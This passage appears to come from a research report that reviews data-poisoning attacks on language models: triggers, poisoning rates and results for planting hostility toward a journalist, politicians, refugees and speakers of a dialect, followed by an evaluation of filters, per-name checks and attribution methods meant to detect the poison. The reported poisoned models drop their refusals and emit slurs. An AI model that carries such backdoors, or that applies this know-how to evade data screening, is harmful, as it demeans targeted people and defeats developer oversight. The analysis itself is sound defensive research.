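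The choice of questions matters at least as much. Without poisoning, Alpaca gave negative answers to none of the questions about Biden but to 35.5% of those about Trump, so a rate of 44.5% after poisoning would be a large increase for Biden but a small one for Trump. The rates of 44.5% for Biden and 97% for Musk therefore don't show that models have become twice as easy to poison. The later experiment, on Musk, used newer models and a much higher poisoning rate, reported only the best attack on each model, and left out answers that didn't discuss the target. Its poisoned answers may also have been more openly negative than the earlier experiment's subtle ones.

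Yan and colleagues suggest that fame explains why OpenAI was the easiest of their targets and abortion the hardest. People have argued about abortion for decades, so the pretraining data would have contained a great deal about it, while OpenAI was fairly new. This explanation is doubtful because text-davinci-003 was negative in only 34% of its answers about abortion even when explicitly told to be, and the poisoned Alpaca came within two points of that. Abortion may have looked resistant only because the poisoned examples were less negative. In *PoisonForge*, words that were more common on the web were easier to plant, although getting a model to use a familiar word differs from changing how it portrays someone.

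There is better evidence about clean examples in the fine-tuning data itself. Alpaca's original dataset has only seven instructions that mention Biden. In one experiment, Yan's team kept 260 poisoned examples and added growing numbers of unslanted ones about him. The target shares follow from the percentages that the team reported:

| Unslanted examples added | Target share | Negative answers about Biden |
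|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 65% | 29.0% |
| 260 | 49% | 21.5% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% |

The attack lost more than two thirds of its effect even though the poisoning rate stayed at 0.5%. The rate of negative answers fell roughly in proportion to the target share, as one would expect if the model was averaging over what it had learned about Biden at this stage. The experiment covered one politician and one small model, and measured only tone. But if a dataset of 52,000 examples had just seven about a sitting president, it would probably have none about a journalist like Varnhoek to weaken the attack.

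## Can poisoning produce hatred of a group, and not only a negative tone?

The experiments on Biden and Musk tested little more than a change of tone. In one attack by Hughes and colleagues, the poisoned and clean examples used the same instructions, and the trigger only switched the answer from neutral to effusively negative. Poison meant to produce hatred of a group would also have to overcome the model's refusals. Developers teach models to refuse partly through preference training, so that stage is a natural place to look for such poison.

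### How a poisoned judgement reaches the model

In the most common form of preference training, a reward model learns from the judged pairs of answers and gives every answer a score *r*. The gap between two scores predicts the judgement:

$$
P(y^{+}\text{ preferred to }y^{-})=\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

Suppose the reward model scores a fair answer about Ilse Varnhoek one point above a sneering one. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, it predicts that 73% of judges would prefer the fair answer. A judgement for the fair answer adds 0.31 to the loss, while a poisoned judgement for the sneering one adds 1.31. The poisoned judgement also pushes the two scores almost three times as hard as the honest one, because the model gave it a lower probability.

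Users don't interact with the reward model, so the poison can reach them only through the language model it helps train. In one training method, called best-of-N, the language model writes N answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the language model on the highest-scoring answers. The process then repeats with the updated language model.

This can amplify a rare behaviour very quickly. If 2% of a model's answers are hostile and it writes 32 answers to each request, the chance that at least one of them is hostile is

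$$
1-0.98^{32}\approx 48\%
$$

A reward model that always picked the hostile answer would raise the share of hostile answers from 2% to 48% in one round, while one that scored hostile answers low would remove them just as efficiently.

### Refugees, Antifa and four other targets

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this process on six targets: refugees, the loose political movement Antifa, Planned Parenthood, Pfizer, Coca-Cola and Shell. They trained separate models to mention each target positively or negatively. The language model was FLAN-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, and the reward model was a smaller model from the same family.

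The researchers poisoned two public datasets. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of judged chatbot answers, 2,000 poisoned pairs made up 4.6% of the data. In SHP, which takes its judgements from Reddit votes, 3,500 poisoned pairs made up 1%. The researchers also put poisoned answers into the fine-tuning data used before the best-of-N rounds, at rates of 2.3% and 5.1%.

These are the percentages of answers that mentioned the target in the intended tone, for some of the 24 combinations:

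| Dataset | Target and tone | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Refugees, positive | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Refugees, negative | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Antifa, negative | 1.9 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 55.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Planned Parenthood, negative | 2.4 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 75.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Pfizer, negative | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
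| SHP | Refugees, positive | 8.1 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| SHP | Refugees, negative | 3.0 | 9.7 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| SHP | Antifa, negative | 13.3 | 23.8 | 26.7 | 38.9 |

The first two rows measure how often the model praised or attacked refugees in answers to ordinary requests on any subject, because the attack aimed to make it bring them up unprompted. The high score for praise and the low score for attacks therefore don't show how the model would speak of refugees when asked about them. A model that mentioned refugees only when asked, and then with contempt, would have scored zero.

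Refugees' vulnerability also doesn't seem to explain the results. Pfizer did even better than refugees in the same dataset, at 0.6%, and FLAN-T5 is unlikely to favor drug companies. On the Reddit data, the ratio of praise of refugees to hostility towards them fell to about two to one.

Baumgärtner and colleagues attribute the uneven results to how strongly the poison affected the reward model and then the language model. They tested how often each poisoned reward model preferred a new poisoned answer to the genuine one that human judges had liked. In HH-RLHF, the reward models preferred the poisoned answer 95.4% of the time for praise of refugees, 82.8% for hostility to Antifa and 72.7% for hostility to refugees. They concluded that an attack needs a rate of at least 82.8% to succeed. The language model also has to produce enough of the answers the attacker wants for the reward model to choose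 from, and every attack worked when more than 5.3% of the language model's answers were of this kind at the start.

That fits the refugee result well. If only 0.3% of answers are hostile and they are spread evenly across requests, about 9% of requests will produce at least one hostile answer in 32 attempts, and this reward model often did not select the hostile answers that appeared.

The explanation is weaker as a general rule, though, because the researchers chose both thresholds from the same 24 results that the thresholds are supposed to explain. They also note one exception in HH-RLHF, where hostility to Coca-Cola reached 11.2%, which they count as a success, with a reward model at only 71.4%. The Reddit attacks on refugees and Coca-Cola also fit the explanation poorly. They had similar reward models (88.4% and 87.1%) and similar starting rates (3.0% and 3.8%), but hostility ended at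 16.4% for refugees and 2.8% for Coca-Cola.

The explanation also leaves open why hostility took hold less well in the first place. Part of the reason is probably the human judgements in the clean data. Averaged over the six targets, a reward model trained on clean HH-RLHF data preferred the positive poisoned answers to the genuine ones 30.5% of the time, and the negative ones only 13.9%. The honest judges had evidently disliked gratuitous hostility, so the poison had to overcome their judgements. Redditors' votes had no such effect, since the clean SHP model chose the negative answers slightly more often than the positive ones, 67.4% to 62.1%. But most of the negative attacks still did worse than the positive ones on SHP, so the judgements can't fully explain the difference.

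In another test, the researchers replaced "refugees" with "migrants" in the hostile answers and scored them again. The reward model poisoned on SHP preferred the edited answers 85.8% of the time, nearly as often as before. When they replaced "Antifa" with "FARC", the Colombian guerrilla group, the rate for the HH-RLHF model fell from 82.8% to 37.2%. A preference for hostility towards one group can apparently carry over to another if people write about the two in similar ways.

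These results all concern sentiment, which PaLM 2 measured by labelling each mention as positive, neutral or negative. Its labels matched the researchers' on 90.2% of a sample, but on only 80% for the negative attacks in HH-RLHF. A complaint that refugees strain the housing budget and a slur against them would both have counted as negative.

(There is some comfort for developers here. When the researchers ranked the poisoned models' answers with a clean reward model, it picked few that mentioned the target until most of them did. Getting the fine-tuning answers and the judgements from different sources would therefore help.)

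### Is half a per cent enough?

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on the judged pairs themselves. Writing *p* for the model in training and *p*₀ for a frozen copy from before this stage, the loss for one pair is

$$
L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)
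$$

Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and a low β lets the model move further from its starting point. A poisoned judgement swaps the two answers, so training on it directly raises the relative probability that the language model gives the answer that should have been rejected.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, 2025) swapped the judgements in some of 42,537 pairs about harmless behaviour and added a trigger to the affected requests. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, was enough for the attack to work, whereas an earlier attack on training with a reward model needed at least 4%. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each.

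The comparison mixes two changes. Here are their results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data, with GPT-4 rating the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5:

| Poisoning rate | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

With randomly chosen pairs, DPO needed about 4% as well. The reduction to 0.5% came from choosing the most influential pairs, which the researchers identified with a model they had already trained on the clean data. A contractor who judges whatever pairs they are given can't do this. The influential pairs also differed between models, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of the other two. DPO may still be the more vulnerable method, since the earlier work found that similar selection didn't help against a reward model, but an attacker would need to be very well informed to succeed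 with 0.5%.

The trigger mattered even more. Without one, the attack needed far more poison, and poisoning 25% of the data, chosen for influence, had roughly the same effect as poisoning 50% chosen at random. The experiment did not test an entity trigger, which would presumably need an amount of poison between those two cases, with and without a trigger, because a group's name is a recognisable pattern but may also appear in honest judgements.

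The study measured harm in general, and its ratings don't separate out hatred of any group. The poisoned models became more willing to help with violent crime, privacy violations and other subjects. The study does show that a few hundred to a couple of thousand bad judgements can undo safety behaviour in the training stage meant to teach it.

### When the group is doing the asking

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to producing racial hatred. The trigger was African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The target was therefore the person typing, whatever they asked about, rather than the usual named person or group. An attack like this could insult someone who asked for help with a tax form.

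The researchers fine-tuned chat models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family on ordinary instructions plus up to 200 poisoned examples, in which a request in the dialect received an answer built on one of ten racial stereotypes. They then put the same questions to the model in the dialect and in standard American English. Detoxify, an automatic classifier of toxic language, scored the answers, apparently on a scale from 0 to 100:

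| Poisoned examples | Reported rate | 1B model, dialect | 1B, standard | 3B model, dialect | 3B, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 1% | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 5% | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0.33% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.66% | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

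(The last three rows used about 15,000 clean examples and the others about 4,000. "1B" and "3B" are billions of parameters.)

The highest scores are alarming, and the gap between dialect and standard English in those rows is large. But the scores vary erratically, which is a reason for caution. The same 200 poisoned examples in the larger dataset raised the smaller model's score to 66.1 but left the larger model's at 2.4, below its score with no poison. Four of the larger model's six poisoned versions were less toxic than its clean version. Abbas and colleagues suggest complex interactions between model size and the trigger. Noise seems at least as likely, because the table has one number per condition and no error bars. They also conclude that larger models are more susceptible, although the larger model scored higher in only three of the six comparisons.

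GPT-4o then judged whether each answer reinforced a stereotype. At the 5% poisoning rate, it found stereotypes in 72% of the 3B model's answers to dialect questions and gave them an average severity of 3.6 out of 5. In two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B, the share was between 32% and 50% and had little relation to the poisoning rate. The researchers don't report the share for clean versions of those two models, so it is unclear how much of the stereotyping the poison caused.

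The two measures often disagreed. Qwen with four poisoned examples had a toxicity score of 0.7, slightly below its clean version, but GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% of its answers. GPT-4o may have overcounted, but a model can portray someone as lazy or criminal in polite language, which a toxicity classifier is likely to miss. Such an answer may still demean a person under the MLCommons definition.

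Abbas and colleagues also asked the models directly for racist content. The clean Llama models refused every time. The poisoned ones complied, often at the first attempt, and used racial slurs that appeared nowhere in the poisoned examples. The slurs must have come from pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice can similarly make a model nastier, even when the fine-tuning data contains no nasty speech. The researchers don't report how often the poisoned models complied, and they cite other work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. If their clean models had not gone through the same fine-tuning, the poison may not be the only cause.

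### Planting abuse directly

Other researchers have poisoned chatbots with openly toxic conversations instead of stand-ins. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) roughly recreated Tay's situation, in which a chatbot keeps learning from its users. They used other chatbots to simulate both honest and malicious users. They attacked BART, a small model they had trained on everyday dialogue, and BlenderBot, a Facebook model whose training emphasised empathy and good conversation.

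In the most effective version of the attack, these shares of replies to harmless messages were toxic after one round of learning:

| Conversations with toxic messages | BART | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 2.66% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 7.60% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier that counted toxic replies recognised only about two thirds of them in testing. Even so, an attacker who reached one conversation in a hundred caused very few toxic replies. Weeks and colleagues also tried backdoors with a trigger word and found that high success rates were harder to achieve than in attacks on text classifiers.

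*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025), a study by several of the same researchers, added a model with proper safety training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. The researchers used two kinds of poison. The first, at a rate of 30%, consisted of offensive replies, including insults, threats and hate speech. The second, at a rate of 10%, was harder to recognise out of context. It mixed biased opinions about people or groups with replies that agreed with a toxic remark or ignored signs of distress.

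| Model | Offensive replies, clean | Offensive, poisoned | Subtler harm, clean | Subtler harm, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.5% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 79.8% |
| BlenderBot | 4.6% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 8.8% | 50.8% | 13.1% | 59.6% |

Those are responses to messages that were already toxic. When the message was harmless, the rate stayed close to zero in every model. The poison thus made the chatbots join in with abuse but not start it, which is closer to what xAI described in Grok's case than to a model that attacks a group whenever someone mentions it.

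Hate speech was only one part of the offensive category, and biased opinion was only one of three parts of the other category. Neither study reports how much of the output attacked people for their identity, so the tables measure toxicity in general and don't show which groups were targeted most.

### Does safety training make open hatred harder to plant?

In the *Optimus* table, Llama-2-Chat gave about as many harmful replies with 10% subtle poison as with 30% open abuse. BART shows the same pattern far more strongly, even though it never had safety training. So the subtler replies must have been easier to learn, or easier to provoke, for some reason other than safety training blocking the open abuse.

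In both studies, BlenderBot's earlier training on gentle conversation seems to have made it somewhat resistant to open abuse, but much less resistant to subtler abuse. Llama-2-Chat had the most safety training of the three models, yet it had the highest rate of offensive replies after poisoning. This doesn't show that safety training is useless, because Llama-2-Chat was also by far the largest model and probably the quickest to learn from new examples, and Cheruvu and colleagues didn't test a Llama 2 without safety training.

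The order of the training stages probably matters more than the strength of the safety training. Safety training comes after pretraining and can counteract poison introduced there, which may be why the compliance backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining failed. Poison introduced in later fine-tuning comes after safety training, and it worked on Llama-2-Chat and the Llama 3.2 models even though they had all already learned to refuse.

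The pretraining half of that argument is weaker, because a model that can't write a coherent speech won't write a hateful one either, regardless of its safety training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives a related reason for studying language switching instead: a model's general capability can distort a harmfulness score.

An attacker with access to a safety-trained model's fine-tuning data can very likely make the model abusive, at least at high poisoning rates or with a distinctive trigger. It is much less certain that the attacker could make it hateful about one group and normal about everything else. None of these experiments asked a poisoned model ordinary questions about an ethnic or religious group and compared its number of hateful answers with that of a clean control model, as the two-case rule would require. A slight bias against the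 group seems easier to plant, mainly because the model doesn't have to stop refusing anything, but this is inferred from experiments with different models, targets and amounts of poison.

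## Can poisoned data be found before training?

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers trained the model on the poisoned examples without screening them first. A real data team can check where its text came from, filter it, and read whatever looks suspicious. Teams usually run the fast checks first, because a pretraining set may hold billions of documents, too many to run a slow test on each one.

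### Where the text came from

A provenance record lists the source of each document or example, who supplied it and when the team collected it, and can include a cryptographic hash of the text. If the team collects the same page more than once, it can compare the versions. For example, an encyclopedia article on harbour contracts might accuse Ilse Varnhoek of taking bribes in the version from 1 March but not mention her in the versions from the day before and the day after. This pattern could come from a malicious edit timed for a snapshot or from a true claim that her friends deleted, so somebody still has to read the article.

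Comparing versions helps detect brief edits and lapsed domains whose content changed after a sale. It requires extra storage and a second round of collection, and it raises many false alarms because web pages often change for harmless reasons. It can't detect a poisoned comment that was already there when the team first collected the page. It also can't expose a contractor who writes poisoned answers, since the record will correctly list a paid contractor as the author.

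### The base-rate problem

The other checks judge the examples themselves, and they all face the same arithmetic. Let *r* be the poisoning rate, *t* the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then

$$
\text{share of flagged examples that are poisoned}=\frac{r\,t}{r\,t+(1-r)\,f}
$$

In one attack, 52 poisoned examples in a training set of 52,000 turned Alpaca against Biden. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned examples, with a false positive rate of 5%, would flag about 47 of the 52. It would also flag about 2,600 of the 51,948 clean examples, so less than 2% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

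If the team deletes everything the filter flags, it loses 5% of its data, which is worthwhile because only five poisoned examples remain, far fewer than 26, the smallest number tested in the Biden experiment. If the team wants to know whether anyone attacked it, someone has to read more than 2,600 flagged examples to find the 47 poisoned ones. In a pretraining set of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, the same filter would flag 50 million clean documents, too many for anyone to read.

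Provenance records can make the flags much more informative. Suppose 40 contractors each wrote 1,300 of the 52,000 examples, and one of them wrote all the poison. The filter flags about 65 examples from each honest contractor and about 109 from the dishonest one, of which 47 are poisoned and 62 are clean. If the false alarms are spread evenly, chance would move these totals by only about eight, so the total of 109 stands out even though most of those flags are wrong.

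### Toxicity and quality filters

A toxicity filter is a classifier trained on texts that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It needs little enough computing power to run on web text, and it should catch the crudest poison, such as slurs and threats. But it has learned how abuse usually looks, so it will often miss false claims and hostility in polite language. For example, the phrase "The well-liked reporter, who took payments from a shipping firm" contains no word typical of abuse, and nothing in the text shows that the claim is false.

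There seem to be no published miss rates for polite smears. The closest measurements are for unsafe behaviour in general. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted 97 unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' chats, among about 41,700 safe ones. They then checked how many of the 97 were among the 100 examples that each filter rated most suspicious. OpenAI's moderation service caught 16.5% of them, while two language models trained as safety filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, caught 34% and 47.4%. On a second collection, where the harm was more explicit, the three caught 28.8%, 86.4% and 89.4%. Filters seem to do much better on the kind of harm they were designed to catch.

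The dialect experiment in the previous section is closer to hatred of a group. It supports the same conclusion, because its toxicity scores often stayed low where GPT-4o found stereotypes.

Toxicity filters also remove harmless speech by and about minorities. The people who label the training texts may not know a dialect well and may mistake its ordinary words for insults. A filter can also treat a group's name as a sign of abuse, because the name appears so often in abuse of that group. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, cite earlier findings that classifiers are more likely to label tweets in African American Vernacular English as abusive. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues measured the effect of a much cruder filter on C4, a web dataset whose makers had removed every page containing a word on a banned list. The filter had removed 42% of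 the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

When a filter removes clean text about a group but misses the smears, it wastes good text and also raises the share of poisoned examples. If a dataset had 200 clean examples about a group and 52 polite smears, the smears would make up 21% of the examples about that group. A filter that removed 42% of the clean examples and none of the smears would leave 116 clean ones, raising the smears' share to 31%.

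Liang and colleagues showed that an attacker who can poison an abuse classifier's training data can deliberately make it mark one group's harmless posts as abusive. A team that filtered its data with such a classifier from a public source would unknowingly remove harmless posts written by members of that group.

Filtering out toxic examples may help only modestly, even when the filter works as intended. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of ways to make language models less toxic, notes that such filtering has generally been less effective than other interventions. Its method keeps toxic examples in the data and penalises the model for learning from them.

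Quality filters look for broken or repetitive text, so they do little to catch hostility, and a well-written smear meets their standards. This fits the earlier result from Graf and colleagues, in which planted comments made little difference to whether a page passed.

### Checks on one name

A team can largely avoid the base-rate problem by testing names instead of single examples. For every person or group in a new batch of data, it counts the examples that mention them and calculates the share that are negative, then compares both numbers with those from a dataset it trusts.

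Counting how often a name appears in the data would be enough to expose some attacks. Alpaca's original data had seven instructions that mention Biden, and the attack added 52, so his name would appear about eight times as often. One person can read all 59 examples in an hour.

Sentiment can make an attack obvious even when the classifier misses more than half of the poison. Suppose 20 clean examples mention Varnhoek and an attacker adds 52 that are subtly negative. If the classifier recognises only 44% of them as negative, the rate for the model that wrote the Biden poison, it flags about 23. If 10% of the clean examples are also critical, the total is 25 negative examples out of 72. At the clean rate of 10%, the expected number is about seven, give or take two or three.

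This check requires a program that recognises names, one pass over the data with a sentiment classifier, and people to investigate the names it flags. If the data contains 100,000 names and the test wrongly flags one in a thousand, people will have to investigate about 100 false alarms, which is tedious but possible.

Unpopular people are the main source of false alarms. Clean Alpaca was already critical of Donald Trump, and a real scandal raises both the number of mentions and the share that are negative, just as an attack would. The check also works poorly for famous targets, because 52 extra examples are hard to notice among many thousands. Attacks on groups are even harder to detect, since a text can be about a group without naming it, and nobody can say how much criticism of a religion is normal.

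Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such a check catches data that makes a model hostile to a person. *Phantom Transfer* comes closest, with a filter that flags examples containing words much more common than in a reference dataset. The filter caught every poisoned example in an ordinary backdoor dataset with no false alarms, though it wrongly flagged 3.6% of a separate clean dataset. But the trigger in the backdoor dataset was a made-up word, which is far easier to notice than a real journalist's name.

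### Review by a language model

A language model can read and judge every example in a dataset too large for a human team to review. Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence that this works against poisoning that gives a model a hostile tone. They had ChatGPT rate each of the 52,002 examples in their poisoned datasets for quality and discarded everything below a threshold. Both the rating method and the threshold came from earlier work on training a better model with less data, so neither was designed to find poison.

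They expected it to work because a poisoned answer follows an instruction that the example doesn't contain. A reader who sees only the question would find the answer oddly slanted and give it a lower score.

Each dataset started with 520 poisoned examples, a rate of 1%. The numbers that were left follow from the sizes and rates that Yan and colleagues report. The last column gives the fall in GPT-4's grade for the poisoned model's answers about the target:

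| Steering | Poisoning rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left | Fall in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 0.03% | 3 | 2.6 |
| Biden, negative | 0.15% | 14 | 2.0 |
| Abortion, negative | 0.70% | 64 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, positive | 0.13% | 12 | 1.0 |
| Abortion, positive | 0.90% | 83 | 0.7 |
| Biden, positive | 1.14% | 106 | 0.7 |

Models trained on the filtered data were about as negative towards OpenAI and Biden as unpoisoned models. Filtering worked less well for abortion, which is unsurprising because 64 poisoned examples remained and 52 had been enough to steer a model against Biden.

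But the filter kept only about 9,200 examples and discarded 82% of the clean data, which makes some of its results much less impressive. In the dataset that praised Biden, it removed 80% of the poison, slightly less than the share of clean data it removed, so it did no better than deleting examples at random.

This is probably because the filter detects hostility only to the extent that it makes an answer worse. As the last column shows, it removed the most poison where the slant did the most damage to the answers, and barely separated poisoned examples from clean ones where the answers stayed good. Crude abuse of Varnhoek would presumably get a low mark, while a fluent, well-organised smear might get a decent one unless the judge has the relevant facts.

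A judge can also look for poison directly. In *Phantom Transfer*, GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples to find suspicious themes, then removed whatever matched them. It caught every poisoned example in the ordinary backdoor dataset, but it also flagged 6% of the rest of that dataset and 7.8% of a clean one. Some of the 6% were rightly flagged, because they were bad examples that lacked only the trigger. If 0.1% of a dataset were poisoned and the judge caught all of it, a false positive rate of 7.8% would mean that only about 1.3% of the flagged examples were poisoned.

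The judge was far more precise when it was given a description of the attack. With that description, it caught every poisoned example in a dataset built to give a model the persona of Adolf Hitler, and wrongly flagged 0.07% of the clean ones. If it did as well on the 52 examples against Biden, about 59% of what it flagged would be poison. On another dataset, it again caught every poisoned example, while the word-frequency filter caught none. A tip that somebody is targeting Varnhoek would therefore make the poison much easier to find, although these tests didn't involve hostility to a named person. A team without a tip has to work at the lower precision.

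For now, the method is affordable only in the later stages of training, because it calls a model once for each example. Checking 52,000 examples this way is cheap, but a pretraining set would require billions of calls.

### Outliers among embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. If the poisoned examples share something that the clean ones lack, their embeddings should all be shifted in roughly the same direction. A program can look for that shift without being told what the examples share.

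The spectral signature is the best-known test of this kind. Call the embedding of example *i* *h*ᵢ, and the average of all the embeddings *μ*. Subtract *μ* from every embedding and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top singular vector *v* is the direction in which the examples differ most from one another. The score of an example is its squared projection on that direction:

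$$
s_i=\big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2
$$

The team removes the examples with the highest scores. This works only if the poison is what makes the examples differ most. Suppose that a share *ε* of them is poisoned and that the poison shifts an embedding by a distance *d*. The shift adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*d*² to the variance in its direction. For *v* to point towards the poison, that has to be more than the variance that clean text already has in its most varied direction. Measuring *d* in standard deviations along that direction, the condition is roughly

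$$
d>\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}
$$

For 52 poisoned examples among 52,000, the shift *d* has to be about 32, which is very large. The program will find ordinary differences, such as the one between recipes and computer code, long before it finds hostility toward a journalist. If the team searches only the examples that mention Varnhoek, 200 clean and 52 poisoned, a shift of 2.5 is enough. Tran, Li and Madry, who introduced the method for image classifiers in 2018, likewise applied it to one label at a time. Chatbot training text has no such labels, but the team can group examples by the names they mention instead.

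Searching for outliers among only the examples that mention one person can flag the wrong ones when most of them are poisoned. If only 20 clean examples mention her, the 52 poisoned ones are the majority and the average is closer to them. The clean examples then get outlier scores nearly seven times as high, so a program that deletes the highest-scoring examples will delete the clean ones. Someone therefore has to look at both clusters before removing either.

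The method takes little compute, since a small model can embed each example in one pass. But general-purpose embeddings mostly represent what a text is about. A fair profile of Varnhoek and an unfair one concern the same woman, newspaper and harbour, so *d* may be small.

Pan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to find training examples biased against a group. They took 10,000 short biographies labelled with a person's occupation and added 150 with a gender bias, which made a model more likely to mistake a female doctor for a nurse. Of the 100 examples that a filter based on general-purpose embeddings ranked highest, only 50 came from the biased set. Removing those 100 and retraining widened the gap between men and women from 0.16 to 0.28 in Llama-3-8B, but narrowed it from 0.08 to 0.04 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers think the filter removed useful examples along with the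 biased ones. The experiment tested a stereotype about jobs, which is very different from hate speech.

### Tracing a bad answer back to the data

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output. It requires a bad output and a model whose gradients the developer can compute, so it can only be used after a model has been trained. A developer can still use it before the main training run by training a trial model on part of the data or by using an existing model.

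The classic tool is the influence function. For a training example *z* and a hostile answer *o*, it is

$$
\text{influence}(z,o)=\nabla L(o)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)
$$

Ren's formula for a single training step compared the same two gradients. The influence formula adds the Hessian, *H*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves as the parameters change. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on the hostile answer would rise if *z* had been left out.

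A toy model with two parameters shows what the Hessian contributes. The gradient is (1, 1) for the hostile answer, (2, 0) for example A and (0, 1) for example B. Without the Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 1, so A appears more responsible for the hostile answer. But suppose the rest of the data constrains the first parameter tightly, with a curvature of 10, and the second loosely, with a curvature of 0.5. Dividing by curvature gives A a score of 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 and B a score of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. B has more influence because the rest of the data does little to counteract it, just as it does little to counteract a few hostile examples about an obscure journalist.

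For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 billion billion entries, which is too many to compute in full. Researchers therefore approximate *H* or leave it out. Leaving it out reduces the formula to a comparison of two gradients again.

#### Against the filters

Pan and colleagues left out the Hessian. They used a safety filter to pick fewer than 200 candidates from the training data, checked them by hand, and searched for other examples with similar gradients. Their method found about 53% of the planted ToxicChat conversations in the top 100, compared with 47.4% for WildGuard. On the more explicit collection, it found between 80% and 86%, a little less than WildGuard.

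The researchers then removed the 100 training examples that attribution ranked highest and retrained the models. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 93.3% of the ToxicChat test prompts when trained on the poisoned mixture, 86.7% after filtering, and 66.7% when trained without the poison. Filtering worked much better for Gemma-2-9B, where the rate fell from 90% to 66.7%. There were only 30 test prompts, so a single answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points. But the Llama result fits the evidence on small doses in earlier sections, since half of the 97 poisoned conversations remained in the training data after filtering.

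For the gender-biased biographies, attribution ranked between 61 and 67 of the 150 biased examples in its top 100, and retraining without them reduced the gap in both models. No moderation service has a category for this kind of bias. Attribution's main advantage over a filter is that it can start from any behaviour someone can demonstrate, including contempt for one particular person.

#### Innocent look-alikes

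Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, found a serious weakness. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, then repeated the test after adding safe look-alikes, such as harmful requests that the model had properly refused. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a method that ranks every unsafe example above every safe one. These are some of the averages, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model for the attribution methods:

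| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety filter) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety filter) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (similarity of gradients) | 0.627 | 0.372 |

The filters flagged few of the harmless look-alikes, but the attribution methods, which compare examples inside the model, wrongly flagged many of them as poison. For a smear against Varnhoek, the most likely look-alikes are articles that report the smear to refute it and fair criticism of her work. A team that deleted everything the attribution methods flagged might therefore delete the refutations.

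Results on the same benchmark were better for false claims. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training data to teach a model false facts, for instance by replacing Microsoft with Google, and then tried to trace the model's false answers to the examples that caused them. Keyword search found 31% of the relevant examples in its first 50 results, and comparing gradients in Llama-3.1-8B found 63%. Comparing activations did as well as comparing gradients. This is probably the most relevant result so far for defamation, where the question is which documents taught the model that Varnhoek took bribes, although the false facts in the test weren't damaging claims about people.

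#### Looking at activations

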